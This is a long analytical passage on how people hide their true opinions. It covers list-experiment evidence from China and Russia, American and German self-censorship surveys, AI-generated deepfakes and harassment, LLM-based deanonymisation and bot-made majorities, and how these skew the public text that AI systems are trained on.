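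Even within one topic, wording can determine whether the conditions hold. In a survey of 1,927 Kenyans after the 2007 election, direct and list questions gave similar estimates of how many people had received money from a party or politician. The list question gave a higher estimate of how many had voted for someone because of the money. Respondents were apparently more embarrassed to admit that the money had influenced their vote than to admit that they had taken it.

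Some false answers come from faulty memory rather than fear or shame. In the first American National Election Study, in 1952, 74% of respondents said they had voted, although official turnout was 63%. Some people lie about voting and others misremember, but a list experiment helps only with the lies. Blair and colleagues conclude that lies explain at most a small part of the error. However, they estimate the effect of lying at seven points, which would be a large part of the 10 to 15 points by which Americans usually overstate turnout. The interval around that estimate runs from zero to nearly the whole overstatement.

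### Support for the government in China

In surveys that use direct questions, around 90% of Chinese citizens usually say they support or trust the central government. Tang's list experiment in the 2012–13 World Values Survey, conducted face to face with a nationally representative sample, found a similar figure of 88%, compared with 92% in direct answers.

Later online experiments found wider gaps. Robinson and Tannenberg (2018), in *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*, reported self-censorship of 16 to 22 percentage points, with the highest levels among wealthy, urban, female and younger respondents. Nicholson and Huang (2022), in *Making the List*, surveyed 1,602 people in the spring of 2018, soon after China abolished the limit on presidential terms. Trust in the central government was 90.4% in direct answers and 76.7% in the list experiment, a gap of 13.7 points, while the gap for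 local government was 5.3 points. After excluding people who gave a neutral answer to the direct question about abolishing the term limit, they found a gap of 22.6 points. Nearly 60% of the remaining respondents said they supported the change, but the list experiment implied about 37% support.

The ranking is plausible, since criticising a mayor is safer than opposing a president's wish to stay in office, but some individual estimates are very rough. The list estimate of trust in local government was 67%, with a 95% interval that reached below 50%, which is too wide to establish a gap of five points. The estimate for the central government is probably not much more precise, because it came from the same sample, split three ways.

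By 2020 the gaps in online surveys were larger still. In June and November of that year, around 94% of respondents expressed support for President Xi Jinping when asked directly, compared with 65–70% in list experiments. Between 85% and 89% agreed directly that China's system of government was best for the country, compared with just above 50% in the list experiments. On most of these measures a majority still supports the government, so the results differ mainly in the size of that majority.

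These results suggest that Chinese citizens became much more guarded after 2013, but the change may come from differences in survey method. The first survey used interviewers and a national sample, while the later ones used online panels and different questions. List experiments in Russia show how much the method can affect results.

### Vladimir Putin and Fidel Castro

In January 2015, Russians who saw a list of three politicians said they supported 1.11 of them on average. Those whose list also included Vladimir Putin said they supported 1.92. The difference implied 81% support for Putin, compared with 86% when people were asked directly. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues concluded in *Is Putin's popularity real?* (2017) that most of his popularity was sincere.

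When the same researchers repeated the work between 2020 and 2022, the gap had grown to about 20 points in most of the lists. Growing repression in those years, including the poisoning and arrest of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, may explain the increase. But Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023), in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, also ran placebo lists, which replaced Putin with somebody Russians could safely like or dislike, such as Fidel Castro, the former leader of Cuba.

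| Survey | Putin: direct | Putin: list | Gap | Castro: direct | Castro: list | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 86–88% | 79–81% | 5–9 | 60% | 51% | 9 |
| March 2021 | 63% | 40–44% | 19–23 | 56% | 34% | 22 |
| June 2022, lists of leaders | 84% | 63% | 21 | 54% | 40% | 14 |
| June 2022, lists of statements | 84% | 55% | 29 | 54% | 23% | 31 |

Russians appeared to exaggerate their support for Castro about as much as their support for Putin. They also appeared to exaggerate their support for Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader who died in 1982, by 22 points. It seems unlikely that people were afraid to admit disliking Castro or Brezhnev. A more likely explanation is that people undercount when a list gets longer, a problem called artificial deflation. They may lose track or answer less carefully.

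If the undercount is the same for everyone, subtracting Castro's gap from Putin's leaves the part that fear could explain. For June 2022, that part is seven points with the lists of leaders and minus two with the lists of statements. The margin of error on the first figure is around 12 points, and neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero. Frye and colleagues judge that Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested, though they cannot rule out some falsification.

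But the undercount varied between politicians. In three experiments in early 2021, list estimates of support for Navalny were between 15% and 23%, close to the direct answers of 20–22%. Either the undercount did not affect him, or it cancelled out hidden support. One theory is that careless answering pulls every estimate towards 50%, which would lower Putin's figure and raise Navalny's. This does not explain the result for Castro, whose support fell from 56% in direct answers to 34% in the list estimate, far below 50%. Without knowing why people undercount, researchers cannot safely correct for it by subtracting a standard amount.

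Both kinds of estimate leave out Russians who declined to take the survey, and only 43% of the people approached in June 2022 cooperated. If those who opposed the war or the president were more likely to refuse, the direct question and the list would both overstate his support, and comparing them would not reveal the error.

### What miscounting does to the other results

Undercounting makes the list estimate too low, which exaggerates how much people pretend when they feel pressure to claim something, such as support for a ruler, and hides some of the denial when they feel pressure to deny something, such as prejudice. Across all the experiments Blair and colleagues collected, the gap averaged 12 points where researchers expected false claims, but less than 4 where they expected false denials. If every list estimate were four points too low, the true gap would be about eight points in both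 cases. The two sets cover different topics, so this is only an illustration, but it is a reason not to treat the small gaps for prejudice as proof of honesty.

The same problem could account for part of the Chinese gaps. Nicholson and Huang checked whether too many people had agreed with everything or with nothing on their lists, and found no sign of it. A placebo list, such as one about a foreign leader or a long-dead emperor, would detect the kind of undercount that affected Castro, but their check would not.

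Miscounting can also push the estimate the other way. Frye and colleagues cite a similar Russian experiment with online samples, in which the list inflated support for Putin. Researchers therefore cannot assume they know the direction of the error, let alone its size. Blair and colleagues were able to test 166 list experiments for signs that the extra statement had changed people's other answers, and 160 passed. This is only partly reassuring, since researchers may never have published or shared experiments that failed.

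### Do anonymous web surveys already solve the problem?

If people mainly want to avoid embarrassment in front of an interviewer, a web form should remove most of the bias without the noise of a list experiment. Blair and colleagues recommend secret ballots, questionnaires that people fill in themselves, and similar methods when the main worry is the interviewer or a bystander. They wanted to test whether the gaps were smaller online but could not separate the effect of the survey type from that of the topic, because researchers tend to study particular topics with particular types of survey.

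The Chinese evidence points the other way, since the small gap came from face-to-face interviews and the large ones from web surveys. Respondents in China may worry less about the interviewer than about the state, which they may think can read what they type. Differences in date, sample and question could equally explain the pattern. A fair test would randomly assign people to an interviewer or a web form, and give both groups a direct question, a list and a placebo list.

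In open societies, it seems reasonable to expect honest answers on most subjects from a web survey that people trust. The same can't be assumed of what people write elsewhere. A list experiment estimates how much people hide from a pollster who has promised confidentiality, and a post under one's own name carries no such promise. In Morales and Samahita's experiment, Americans' answers moved towards the prevailing norm when those answers might appear on Twitter, which suggests that people can hide more in public than they do from pollsters.

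### Americans who say they hold back

Surveys that ask people whether they censor themselves give much larger numbers than list experiments, and those numbers have risen. Gibson and Sutherland, in *Keeping Your Mouth Shut*, found that the share of Americans who do not feel free to express their views rose from 13% in 1954, during the McCarthy era, to 46% in 2020. In Germany, the share who felt they could freely express their political opinions fell from 83% in 1971 to 45% in 2021, according to research that Gibson (2025) cites in *Reluctance to Speak Your Mind*.

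The American question asks whether people feel "as free to speak your mind as you used to", so it measures change. Someone who has always kept quiet can truthfully say they feel as free as ever, while an outspoken person who has become slightly more careful counts as less free. This may help explain one of Gibson's more surprising results. In 1987, Black Americans were somewhat more likely than white Americans to say they felt less free, but by 2022 white Americans were more likely to say so, by about 20 points. Pressure on white Americans may have grown faster, but the two groups may also have been comparing the present with very different pasts. *Keeping Your Mouth Shut*, on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy, adds that people will understand "free to speak your mind" in different ways.

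Gibson and Sutherland connect the rise in self-censorship to affective polarisation, the hostility that supporters of one party feel towards supporters of the other. Both grew over the same decades, but that alone does not show that they are connected. In the 2020 data, more polarised people were not more likely to censor themselves. Gibson suggests that polarisation may now be so widespread that too little variation remains to show a link, which is possible but hard to test.

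Education was the strongest predictor of self-censorship in the study. According to WashU's news article *Free speech?*, 27% of Americans without a high school diploma censored themselves, compared with 45% of those with at least some college. More educated people may have more to lose, or they may spend more time in settings where politics comes up.

Other surveys ask about the present, with similar results:

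- In a 2022 survey of about 1,500 Americans, 45% were worried about expressing their views to close family and 62% about speaking out in their community, as Gibson (2025) reports in *Self-censorship and the 'spiral of silence'*.
- The Cato Institute's figure of 62% for 2020 was up from 58% in 2017, according to Ekins (2020), who ran the survey. It was 77% among Republicans and 52% among Democrats.
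- In August 2025, 65% of 813 respondents to a survey for the Freedom Forum said they were afraid to speak freely, as Calvert (2025) reports in *Fear of Speaking Out Online*. The figure was 82% in Generation Z and 58% among baby boomers. The most common reason was fear of violence, at 42%, and 27% were afraid to post controversial thoughts online in case the government punished them.

Populace, a nonpartisan American think tank, goes further and argues that there is a hidden consensus. *Commitment to democracy doesn't end at the ballot box*, an article by the free-speech advocacy group FIRE, summarises a Populace survey as showing that Americans agree on a lot but are afraid to say it. In the survey, 58% felt they could not speak honestly on contentious subjects and 61% admitted to censoring themselves to avoid offending others. Those two figures cannot show that people secretly agree, which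 would require comparing private and public answers issue by issue. Comparing hidden views between groups such as Democrats and Republicans also requires very large samples, because a list experiment with 2,000 people can reliably detect only differences of more than 20 percentage points.

### Why widespread silence can leave the picture intact

We can learn little about the error in publicly expressed opinion from the share of people who hold back. Suppose 1,000 people are evenly divided on an issue, and 460 of them keep quiet.

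| Who keeps quiet | Opponents still speaking | Supporters still speaking | Opponents' share of public opinion | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 230 opponents, 230 supporters | 270 | 270 | 50% | 0 points |
| 260 opponents, 200 supporters | 240 | 300 | 44% | 6 points |
| 460 opponents, no supporters | 40 | 500 | 7% | 43 points |

A survey about self-censorship would get the same result in all three towns. The important difference is whether one side keeps quiet more than the other, and asking people if they "sometimes" hold back doesn't show which views they withheld. The difference Cato found between the parties suggests that silence is uneven, but people in the same party disagree about many things, and someone who holds back one opinion may speak freely about the rest.

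During the McCarthy era, persecution fell mainly on communists and people suspected of sympathizing with them. If nearly all of them had stopped expressing their views, the national rate of self-censorship would barely have changed, but the public record of those views would have almost disappeared.

### How wide the gaps are by topic

For the topics researchers have tested most in open societies, the average gap between direct and list answers is between zero and about ten points. Researchers cannot distinguish the gap from chance for racial and religious prejudice or for attitudes to gay and lesbian people. The gap is around seven points for false claims about voting, though some of that is uncertain. It averages eight points for denials of vote buying, which researchers study mostly in developing countries.

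Under repressive governments, the raw gaps vary widely, from 4 points in Tang's Chinese survey to 45 in one of the experiments that Blair and colleagues collected. In China, the gaps are largest on questions about the ruler's power and the political system, such as the presidential term limit, and smaller on questions about local government. In Russia, the Castro lists suggest that miscounting could explain all or nearly all of the gap. Until researchers run similar checks in China, the gaps of 20 points or more there are better read as a sign of serious pressure than as a measure of how many people are pretending.

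## Do fabricated media and AI-enabled harassment make people hide their views?

Few of the measurements so far involve direct attacks on people for what they said. AI has made several kinds of attack easier. For example, a stranger with one photograph can now produce a sexual image of the person in it within seconds. Many people, especially women, say in surveys that online abuse makes them hold back, and a very large study of Wikipedia found that editors contribute less after an insult. It is harder to say how much AI adds, because nobody seems to have run an experiment that separates its effect on people's willingness to speak from that of older kinds of harassment.

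### Fabricated evidence against a speaker

A deepfake is a realistic image, video or recording, usually AI-generated, that shows a real person doing or saying something they never did. Before these tools existed, disgracing a speaker required a real secret or a crude forgery, so a blameless past offered more protection than it does now. In Kuran's framework, deepfakes increase the damage to reputation that a speaker risks, probably most for people whose families or employers punish sexual scandal severely. In interviews for *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026), one woman called deepfakes "almost like a weapon". Another had used an app to make playful intimate videos with a boyfriend. After she married someone else, the ex-boyfriend sent the videos to her husband, and she was terrified of a divorce.

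Exposing a deepfake may not undo the damage. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are* describes a 2021 experiment with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands, in which deepfakes of politicians hurt their reputations even among viewers who recognised the videos as fake. But the experiment only measured what viewers thought, and a politician with a damaged reputation may speak more rather than self-censor.

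Fabricated images are now very easy to make. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of the message board 4chan, describes the barrier to producing them as "remarkably low". In January 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimated from a sample that Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, or 190 a minute. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) catalogues requests that are often a single short instruction, such as changing a dress to transparent red. These counts cannot show whether the people pictured went on to post less.

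Some targets did not go quiet. Delaney (2026), in *Countless strangers wanted Caitlin dead for doing a 'good deed'*, interviewed Caitlin Roper, an Australian activist whose organisation had campaigned against video games featuring rape. For eight months she received death threats and deepfakes of herself being tortured, and strangers published her home address. Posetti and Williams (2026), in *Nudification, 'synthetic' rape... online violence against female journalists is an escalating crisis*, describe an AI-generated video of the British MP Jess Asato being drugged in preparation for rape. Asato campaigns for tougher laws against such images. Both women resemble Noelle-Neumann's "hard core", people who no longer let the threat of isolation silence them. But reporters can easily find targets who are still talking and will rarely find those who closed their accounts, so well-known cases are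 a poor guide to how often attacks silence people.

### What women in public life report

UN Women, the United Nations agency for gender equality, commissioned a survey of likely targets of online violence in late 2025. In *Tipping point*, Posetti, Williams and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 641 women in 119 countries, most of them journalists, activists or writers. Overall, 41% said they censored themselves on social media because of online violence, and 19% said they did so at work.

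| Group (women could choose more than one) | Self-censor on social media | Self-censor at work | Targeted with deepfakes or manipulated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists and media workers | 45% | 22% | 5% |
| Human rights defenders and activists | 43% | 20% | 8% |
| Writers and other public communicators | 50% | 26% | 10% |
| All women surveyed | 41% | 19% | 6% |

The overall figure of 41% is lower than the figure for any of the three groups, probably because women with several public roles, who may self-censor more, count once in the total but in more than one group.

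The researchers recruited through the networks of UN Women, UNESCO and the International Center for Journalists, and asked people to pass the survey on. They say themselves that the results are not generalisable. A sample like this can establish that the problem exists in many countries and professions, and it can show how it happens. One Indian environmental journalist described thousands of WhatsApp messages branding her a traitor, after which local activists confronted her relatives and she withdrew from investigative reporting. (Forwarded text was enough to do that, with no deepfake involved.)

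The survey cannot show what share of women in public life censor themselves, because women who have suffered abuse have more reason to respond. Suppose 20% of women journalists censor themselves because of online violence, and those women are three times as likely as their colleagues to respond. The share among respondents would then be 43%. Some bias probably lowers the figure, since women who have left journalism may no longer be on any mailing list.

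The same difficulty affects the most alarming comparison in the survey. In 2020, 30% of the women journalists surveyed said they censored themselves on social media, and in 2025, 45% did. Posetti and colleagues report that the difference is highly statistically significant, but their test assumes random samples, and these were two different groups of volunteers. If the true rate was 20% in both years, the whole rise could have occurred because self-censoring journalists went from being 1.7 times as likely as others to respond to being 3.3 times as likely. A shift that large is not especially likely, because the two surveys used similar methods and the same question. The rise is therefore probably at least partly real, but its size is uncertain.

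The survey also does not show that AI caused the silence. Even if every woman who had been the target of a deepfake censored herself, that would account for only 6 of the 41 percentage points, so at least five in six of the women who held back had not been targets. An earlier analysis of the same survey found that one in four women had experienced AI-assisted abuse. By the same arithmetic, at least about two in five of those who censored themselves had experienced none. Some of them may be afraid of becoming targets, but the survey did not ask about that fear separately.

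Older figures for self-censorship were already high. The Markup's *1 in 6 congresswomen targeted by AI generated sexually explicit deepfakes* (2024) cites research in which 41% of women aged 18 to 29 censored themselves to avoid online harassment. That figure appears to come from a 2016 Data & Society report, published years before people could use chatbots to make fake nude images of strangers.

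### Surveys of the general population

The Deutscher Frauenrat, an umbrella group that lobbies for women's interests in Germany, commissioned a representative survey of 1,380 women aged 18 to 74 and published it on 28 September 2026. Its *Digitale Gewalt lässt Frauen online verstummen* reports that two thirds of the women changed their behaviour online because they were worried about digital violence. Among young women, more than three quarters did. ntv's *Frauenrat* (2026) reports that women also become quieter when they have only heard about cases from others. A single attack can therefore affect many more people than its target.

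But the two-thirds figure covers several kinds of behaviour, including sharing fewer pictures and avoiding some online activities. A woman who stops posting holiday photographs has not hidden an opinion, so the figure is an upper limit on self-censorship in this report's sense, and the true share may be much lower. The survey also covered only women, and men may have become more careful too.

The other large survey of 2026 covered more than 7,200 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States. A team led by RMIT University in Melbourne asked whether anyone had used AI to create or alter intimate images of them without consent, shared such images or threatened to release them. According to Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026), which reports the university's statement, 7% had experienced at least one of these since turning 18. Men reported it more than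 twice as often as women, at 10.2% against 3.8%, though women reported more fear for their safety and more harm to their health. Almost 87% of the victims reported some effect on their health, relationships, work or finances. The published figures do not include how many stopped speaking online. (RMIT University's *AI-generated image-based sexual abuse* lists Google's trust and safety researchers among the partners in the project.)

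The two surveys differ sharply on how common such images are. In the German one, a fifth of women aged 18 to 39 had been confronted with sexualised deepfakes of themselves, compared with a rate of 3.8% among women in the other survey. Age explains only part of the difference. Women under 40 make up somewhat more than a third of women in the age range the German survey covered, so even if no older woman had been a target, the overall rate would be about 7%, nearly twice that in the other survey. Differences in wording could account for the rest. Until someone asks both populations the same question, the safest conclusion is that several per cent of adults have been targets and many more fear becoming one.

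The Technical University of Munich surveyed 1,114 politically active people in Germany in 2024, mostly politicians, for HateAid's *Angegriffen & alleingelassen* (2025). Among them, 63% of women and 53% of men had experienced hostility online. Nearly a quarter of the women had received threats of sexual violence, compared with 3% of the men. This sample is not representative either. Most of the attacks targeted the person's political position, so they could skew the public record by silencing one side of an argument more than the other.

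### The missing experiment

Researchers have run experiments on deepfakes and on threats, but none that combine the two. Eaton, Scott and colleagues (2025) showed 1,925 adults in three countries digitally generated nude images, varying the race and gender of the supposed victim, to measure how much people blamed the victim and how much harm they saw. The participants were judging someone else's situation, and nobody asked them to speak. Bondeli (2024), in *Threats of Violence and Political Ambition*, surveyed 4,582 Americans and randomised an intervention about violence against politicians that did not involve deepfakes. He found that Americans on average overestimate the risk politicians face, and that women and minorities overestimate it most. Where fear exceeds the danger, accurate information might bring some people back into public life.

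An experiment that isolated the effect of AI would need at least three groups. One would read about a speaker who received insults and threats, another about a speaker who received the same insults and threats plus a deepfake, and the third about something unrelated. Participants would then decide whether to publish an opinion under their own name, as in Morales and Samahita's study. The difference between the first two groups in the share who chose to publish would be the effect of the deepfake. If that effect were as small as that of the backlash warning in their study, the experiment would need thousands of participants to detect it.

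### What one insult costs Wikipedia

The strongest evidence about actual behaviour predates generative AI. In *Toxic comments reduce the activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia*, Smirnov, Oprea and Strohmaier (2023) analysed all 57 million comments on the personal discussion pages of 8.5 million editors in six languages. They used a program trained on human ratings to score each comment on six measures, such as insult or threat, and called it toxic if any score was at least 0.8, meaning that about eight in ten raters would object to it. About 1.4% of the editors had received at least one toxic comment.

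They then counted each editor's active days (days with at least one edit) in the 100 days before the comment and the 100 days after. Simply comparing the two counts would mislead, because people receive comments when they are busy editing. More than 40% of the recipients were active in the day before the insult, and their activity would have fallen from that peak anyway.

The researchers therefore needed a group of equally busy editors who had received an ordinary comment instead. Because every edit is another chance to annoy someone, editors who attract insults are more active than average. To imitate this, the researchers ran a kind of lottery on the comparison group, giving each edit a small probability p of drawing an imaginary toxic comment, and kept only editors who drew at least one. They adjusted p until the remaining editors had been as active, on average, in the previous 100 days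 as those who received real insults. The loss is then

Δ = (after − before, toxic comment) − (after − before, ordinary comment)

If insulted editors went from 20 active days to 17 while the comparison group went from 20 to 18.2, the insult would have reduced their activity by 1.2 days.

| Wikipedia edition | Insulted editors compared | Active days lost per editor |
|---|---|---|
| French | 2,239 | 1.85 |
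| Russian | 1,134 | 1.22 |
| English | 36,332 | 1.21 |
| Spanish | 2,446 | 0.56 |
| German | 10,346 | 0.55 |
| Italian | 3,567 | 0.34 |

The losses are statistically significant in all six editions, and more severe comments were followed by larger drops. An average of 1.2 days sounds trivial, but as in the Swiss experiment, a small average can hide large effects on a few people. Multiplied by the 80,000 or so insulted editors of the English edition, it comes to about 97,000 days, which the researchers express as 265 human-years. (Many of those days might have contained only a single edit.)

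New editors are already the most likely to leave. On English Wikipedia, 47% of editors leave after their first contribution, compared with 0.7% of those who reach their hundredth. In every edition studied, the risk of leaving was higher after a toxic comment than after other contributions, for new and experienced editors alike. In the researchers' computer simulation, about 200 of 1,000 new editors became long-term contributors in a non-toxic environment, and almost none did in a toxic one. The toxic scenario applies the higher risk of leaving after every contribution, so it is a worst case rather than a description of Wikipedia today.

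The matching equalises how active editors were but not why they attracted hostility. An editor who is in a quarrel, or whose work others keep deleting, is more likely both to be insulted and to give up, even if the insult itself has no effect. The larger drops in activity after nastier comments fit a causal effect, but worse quarrels may also produce nastier comments. The study measures lost participation, and fear is only one possible cause, since editors may also leave because they are hurt or fed up. It has no data on whether the editors who left held different views from those who stayed.

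The data end between November 2021 and August 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so people wrote practically all of these insults by hand. AI mainly increases the number of insults one hostile person can send. If each insult still led to a loss of 1.2 active days and ten times as many English editors received one, the edition would lose nearly a million active days. But most recipients in the study received only one toxic comment, so the study shows little about what happens to someone who receives 500 in an afternoon. People might also shrug off abuse they believe a machine wrote, or find it more frightening because they can't tell how many real enemies they have.

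### Identifying and monitoring speakers

An anonymous account protects its owner only while nobody can link it to a name. Writing contains clues to its author, such as a home town, a profession or a turn of phrase, and AI can compare these clues across far more text than a human investigator could read. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues tested this in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026). Older automated methods matched almost none of the accounts, while LLMs correctly matched up to 68%, with nine in ten of their proposed matches right.

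Kuran's theory predicts that these methods should affect even people who are never identified. If someone would lose their job if identified, the expected loss from a post is the value of the job times the chance of identification, so raising that chance from 1% to 10% makes the expected loss ten times as large. The higher chance also applies to old posts, which people wrote when the chance was lower and may now delete. No study seems to have measured whether people write less on anonymous accounts after learning about these methods.

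Governments can use similar tools on people who post under their own names. In March 2025, Axios reported that the US State Department would use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders for apparent support for Hamas, under a programme called "Catch and Revoke". In June the department began asking student visa applicants to make their profiles public. Academic associations had already sued over the arrest and deportation of pro-Palestinian students and scholars. In September 2025 a federal judge in Massachusetts, William Young, ruled in *AAUP v. Rubio* that officials had violated the First Amendment by targeting noncitizens for their political speech. The following month, three labour unions sued over the monitoring itself, saying that members had deleted posts or stopped discussing politics online.

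Evidence from a lawsuit is limited because plaintiffs choose witnesses who support their case and need to show harm to sue. The role of AI is also less clear than it seemed from the headlines. Testimony at the Massachusetts trial described government analysts working through thousands of names, many from a website that profiles critics of Israel. Still, the effect on speech hardly depends on how well the software works. A student who cannot find out whether a machine reads her posts, and who could lose her right to stay in the country, has good reason to avoid the subject. She has much more at stake than the participants in the Swiss experiment, so the small effects found there are probably a poor guide to how she would behave.

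### Simulated majorities

In both Kuran's theory and Noelle-Neumann's, people consider what others seem to think before they speak. Anyone who can make an opinion look popular can therefore change what real people say without threatening anybody. Fake accounts used to require paid staff or repetitive scripts, but a language model can give each account its own history, style and arguments.

In the example of the street of ten neighbours, one fake resident might be enough to keep people hiding their views. After meeting the former patient, the teacher was willing to speak against the clinic ban if at least one person in ten openly opposed it, and one neighbour did. If a fake resident who supports the ban joins the online group, the teacher sees one opponent among 11 people, or 9%, and stays on the side of the ban. The neighbours who would have followed her, one after another, don't speak out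 either, so nine real people continue to support the ban in public.

That street was set up so that a small change would tip it, and real groups are probably more stable. Ross and colleagues simulated a larger network in *Are social bots a real threat?* (2019) and found that automated accounts making up 2–4% of participants could be enough to decide which opinion came to dominate. But that result depends on the simulation's assumptions about how strongly people react to the apparent majority, and Morales and Samahita's participants reacted weakly. If people respond to fake accounts as weakly as those participants did, an operation that shifted the apparent balance by 20 points would change the behaviour of about two people in 100.

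King, Pan and Roberts estimated in 2017 that the Chinese government fabricated about 448 million social media posts a year. They found that most of the posts praised the country or changed the subject instead of attacking critics, which suggests that people who run fake accounts may not want an argument. Such posts add false opinions to the public record whether or not they silence anyone.

### Do rules against online abuse free speech or chill it?

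Penney, who ran the study of Wikipedia readership, and the legal scholar Danielle Citron argue in *When Law Frees Us to Speak* (2019) that some legal rules can increase speech. They reason that abuse drives people out of public discussion, so a law against it can bring some of them back, partly by deterring attackers and partly by showing victims that society is on their side. In Penney's survey of American internet users, women were more likely than men to say that a law against online harassment would encourage them to take part. But the law was hypothetical, and respondents were predicting their own behaviour.

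Critics worry that laws against this kind of abuse could also suppress lawful speech. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 made it a federal crime to publish intimate images, including deepfakes, without consent, and required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, opposed the act, arguing that platforms with only two days to decide may delete lawful posts to be safe, and that people could file false complaints to remove criticism. Some women in the UN Women survey were also concerned that those in power could abuse laws against online offences.

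The evidence on deterrence is discouraging so far. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied three forums around the time when the act's passage became nearly certain and, a week later, the major deepfake site MrDeepfakes closed. They used other genres of pornography on the same forums to estimate how much deepfake activity there would have been without these events. Sharing of deepfakes and requests for them rose above that estimate. Some of the increase may have come from MrDeepfakes users moving to these forums, and the study cannot separate the effects of the two events because they happened so close together. It also measured the response to the law's passage more than to its enforcement, since platforms had a year to set up removal systems.

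Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*, found that people in countries with laws specifically against such images still reported making them or being victims of them. The researchers took this as a sign that the laws do not deter enough. But this is weak evidence, because some people will break any law, and nobody can tell how much these laws prevented without knowing how many images there would have been otherwise.

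Penney and Citron argue that a law might reassure victims even if it fails to deter attackers. But it can only do so if victims see it working. A quarter of the women in the UN Women survey had gone to the police. Of those who had, 10% said it led to charges, and 27% said officers were reluctant or refused to investigate. About a quarter of them said the police made them feel responsible for protecting themselves, for example by leaving social media or not speaking publicly about controversial issues.

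There is only limited evidence, however, that such rules silence ordinary users. Maaß and colleagues saw no clear effect from Germany's hate-speech law, though people did tweet less after receiving automated copyright threats. A notice sent to someone personally may therefore deter speech more than a law they have only heard of. If so, the effect of such rules would depend largely on how often platforms and police contact people who have done nothing wrong.

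Both effects could occur at once in different people. In May 2026, Deutscher Frauenrat's *Stellungnahme des Deutschen Frauenrates* (2026) welcomed a German bill on digital violence, partly because women were withdrawing from public life online. Nine in ten women in the organization's later survey wanted effective legal protection, but that does not show they would speak more once they had it. A fair test would follow people who had suffered abuse and people who had not, before and after such a law took effect, in places that adopted it at different times. The first group should post more if Penney is right, and the second should post less if the critics are right.

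## Does public text give AI a distorted picture of what people value?

Public text gives a skewed picture of opinion because a small, unrepresentative minority writes most of it. Experiments also show that changing a model's training text changes the model. It is much less clear how much of the skew comes from fear, since nobody seems to have traced a gap in a trained model back to views that people were afraid to post.

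### The arithmetic of selective silence

Suppose a share p of the population holds view A. The people who hold it post at rate a, and everyone else posts at rate b. A's share of the posts is then

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Suppose 400 of 1,000 people hold view A and the other 600 oppose it. If 30% of supporters and 10% of opponents each write one post giving their view, 120 of the 180 posts, or 67%, support A. A minority view then looks like a two-to-one majority, although nobody has written anything false. If one in five of the opponents who post expresses support for A instead, 12 posts change sides and A's share rises to 73%.

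Only the ratio of the two rates matters. The odds of A in the record equal the odds in the population (here two to three) multiplied by a/b (here three), which gives two to one. Anyone who knew the ratio could calculate the true split, but a developer cannot learn the ratio from the posts alone, however many they collect.

In Morales and Samahita's experiment, about 40% of people with strongly liberal views agreed to publish them, compared with about 23% of people with strongly conservative views. If two groups of equal size posted at those rates, the more vocal group would produce 63% of the posts, 13 points more than its share of the population. Fear would explain only part of that difference, as it did in the experiment.

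### Who writes the public record

In a September 2020 Pew Research Center survey, 70% of American social media users said they rarely or never posted about political or social issues, and only 9% said they often did, according to AllSides' *70% of U.S. social media users never or rarely post or share* (2021). Posting was more common in each party's more ideological wing. Among Republicans, 32% of conservatives posted about these issues more than rarely, compared with 17% of moderates and liberals. Among Democrats, 44% of liberals did, compared with 23% of the rest. If a party's two wings had equal numbers of social media users, the more ideological wing would supply about 65% of those who post more than rarely.

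This kind of skew makes the public look more divided than it is, though it doesn't necessarily shift the average. It can also arise without fear, since moderates may care less about politics.

The direction of the skew can change quickly. Around 2019, Americans who strongly disapproved of Donald Trump wrote most of the tweets about national politics, according to beSpacific's *Most of the political tweets you see are from a minority*. Törnberg (2025), in *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024*, found that posting on the platform then swung by nearly 50 percentage points from Democrats towards Republicans. American opinion moved far less, so a developer's picture of that opinion would depend heavily on the year they collected the tweets.

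Sauvik Das of Carnegie Mellon University and Adam Kramer of Facebook came closest to observing self-censorship directly. For their 2013 study *Self-Censorship on Facebook*, they followed 3.9 million users for 17 days and counted how often people typed more than five characters into a post or comment box and then did not post them. They found that 71% of users did this at least once. Users dropped 33% of the posts they started, according to HuffPost's *Self-Censorship on Facebook is Common, Study Finds*. They dropped posts more often than comments, and most often when writing status updates or posts to groups, which fits the idea that people hesitate when they are unsure who will read them.

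But Das and Kramer used "self-censorship" for anything that people typed and abandoned, including bad jokes and half-finished birthday wishes. In a smaller study that Big Think describes, the reasons people gave for holding back included not wanting to start an argument and worrying that a post might offend or hurt someone. The first may be fear of the consequences, while the second may be ordinary kindness. People with politically diverse friends also dropped fewer posts, which is awkward for the theory that people go quiet when they expect disagreement. (People who enjoy disagreement may just have more varied friends.)

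### Fear, boredom, privacy and changing platforms

People now seem to be posting less. The British media regulator Ofcom reported in April 2026 that 49% of adult social media users actively post, share or comment, down from 61% in 2024. Some of the people it interviewed had stopped posting, and others preferred posts that disappear after a short time. Temporary posts are much less likely to end up in training data, even when they are candid.

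Fear probably explains part of the decline in posting. The share of users who thought the benefits of being online outweighed the risks fell from 72% to 59% in a year, according to MLex's *Active social media usage decreases among UK adults, research finds* (2026), and Wikipedia editors who were insulted contributed less afterwards. But the share of British adults exploring new websites also fell, from 70% to 56%. Visiting a new website carries little social risk, so a general loss of interest in the internet may explain much of the decline in posting.

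These causes affect the record differently. Boredom shortens it but leaves the balance of views roughly intact if both sides get bored at the same rate. People who move to a private group chat may still speak freely, but developers who collect public text cannot see what they say. When a platform changes hands or reputation, one political camp may move elsewhere. Fear of attack should reduce posts on one side of a sensitive subject, but not posts about gardening. Ofcom's totals do not separate subjects or sides, so they cannot show how much of the 12-point fall is self-censorship.

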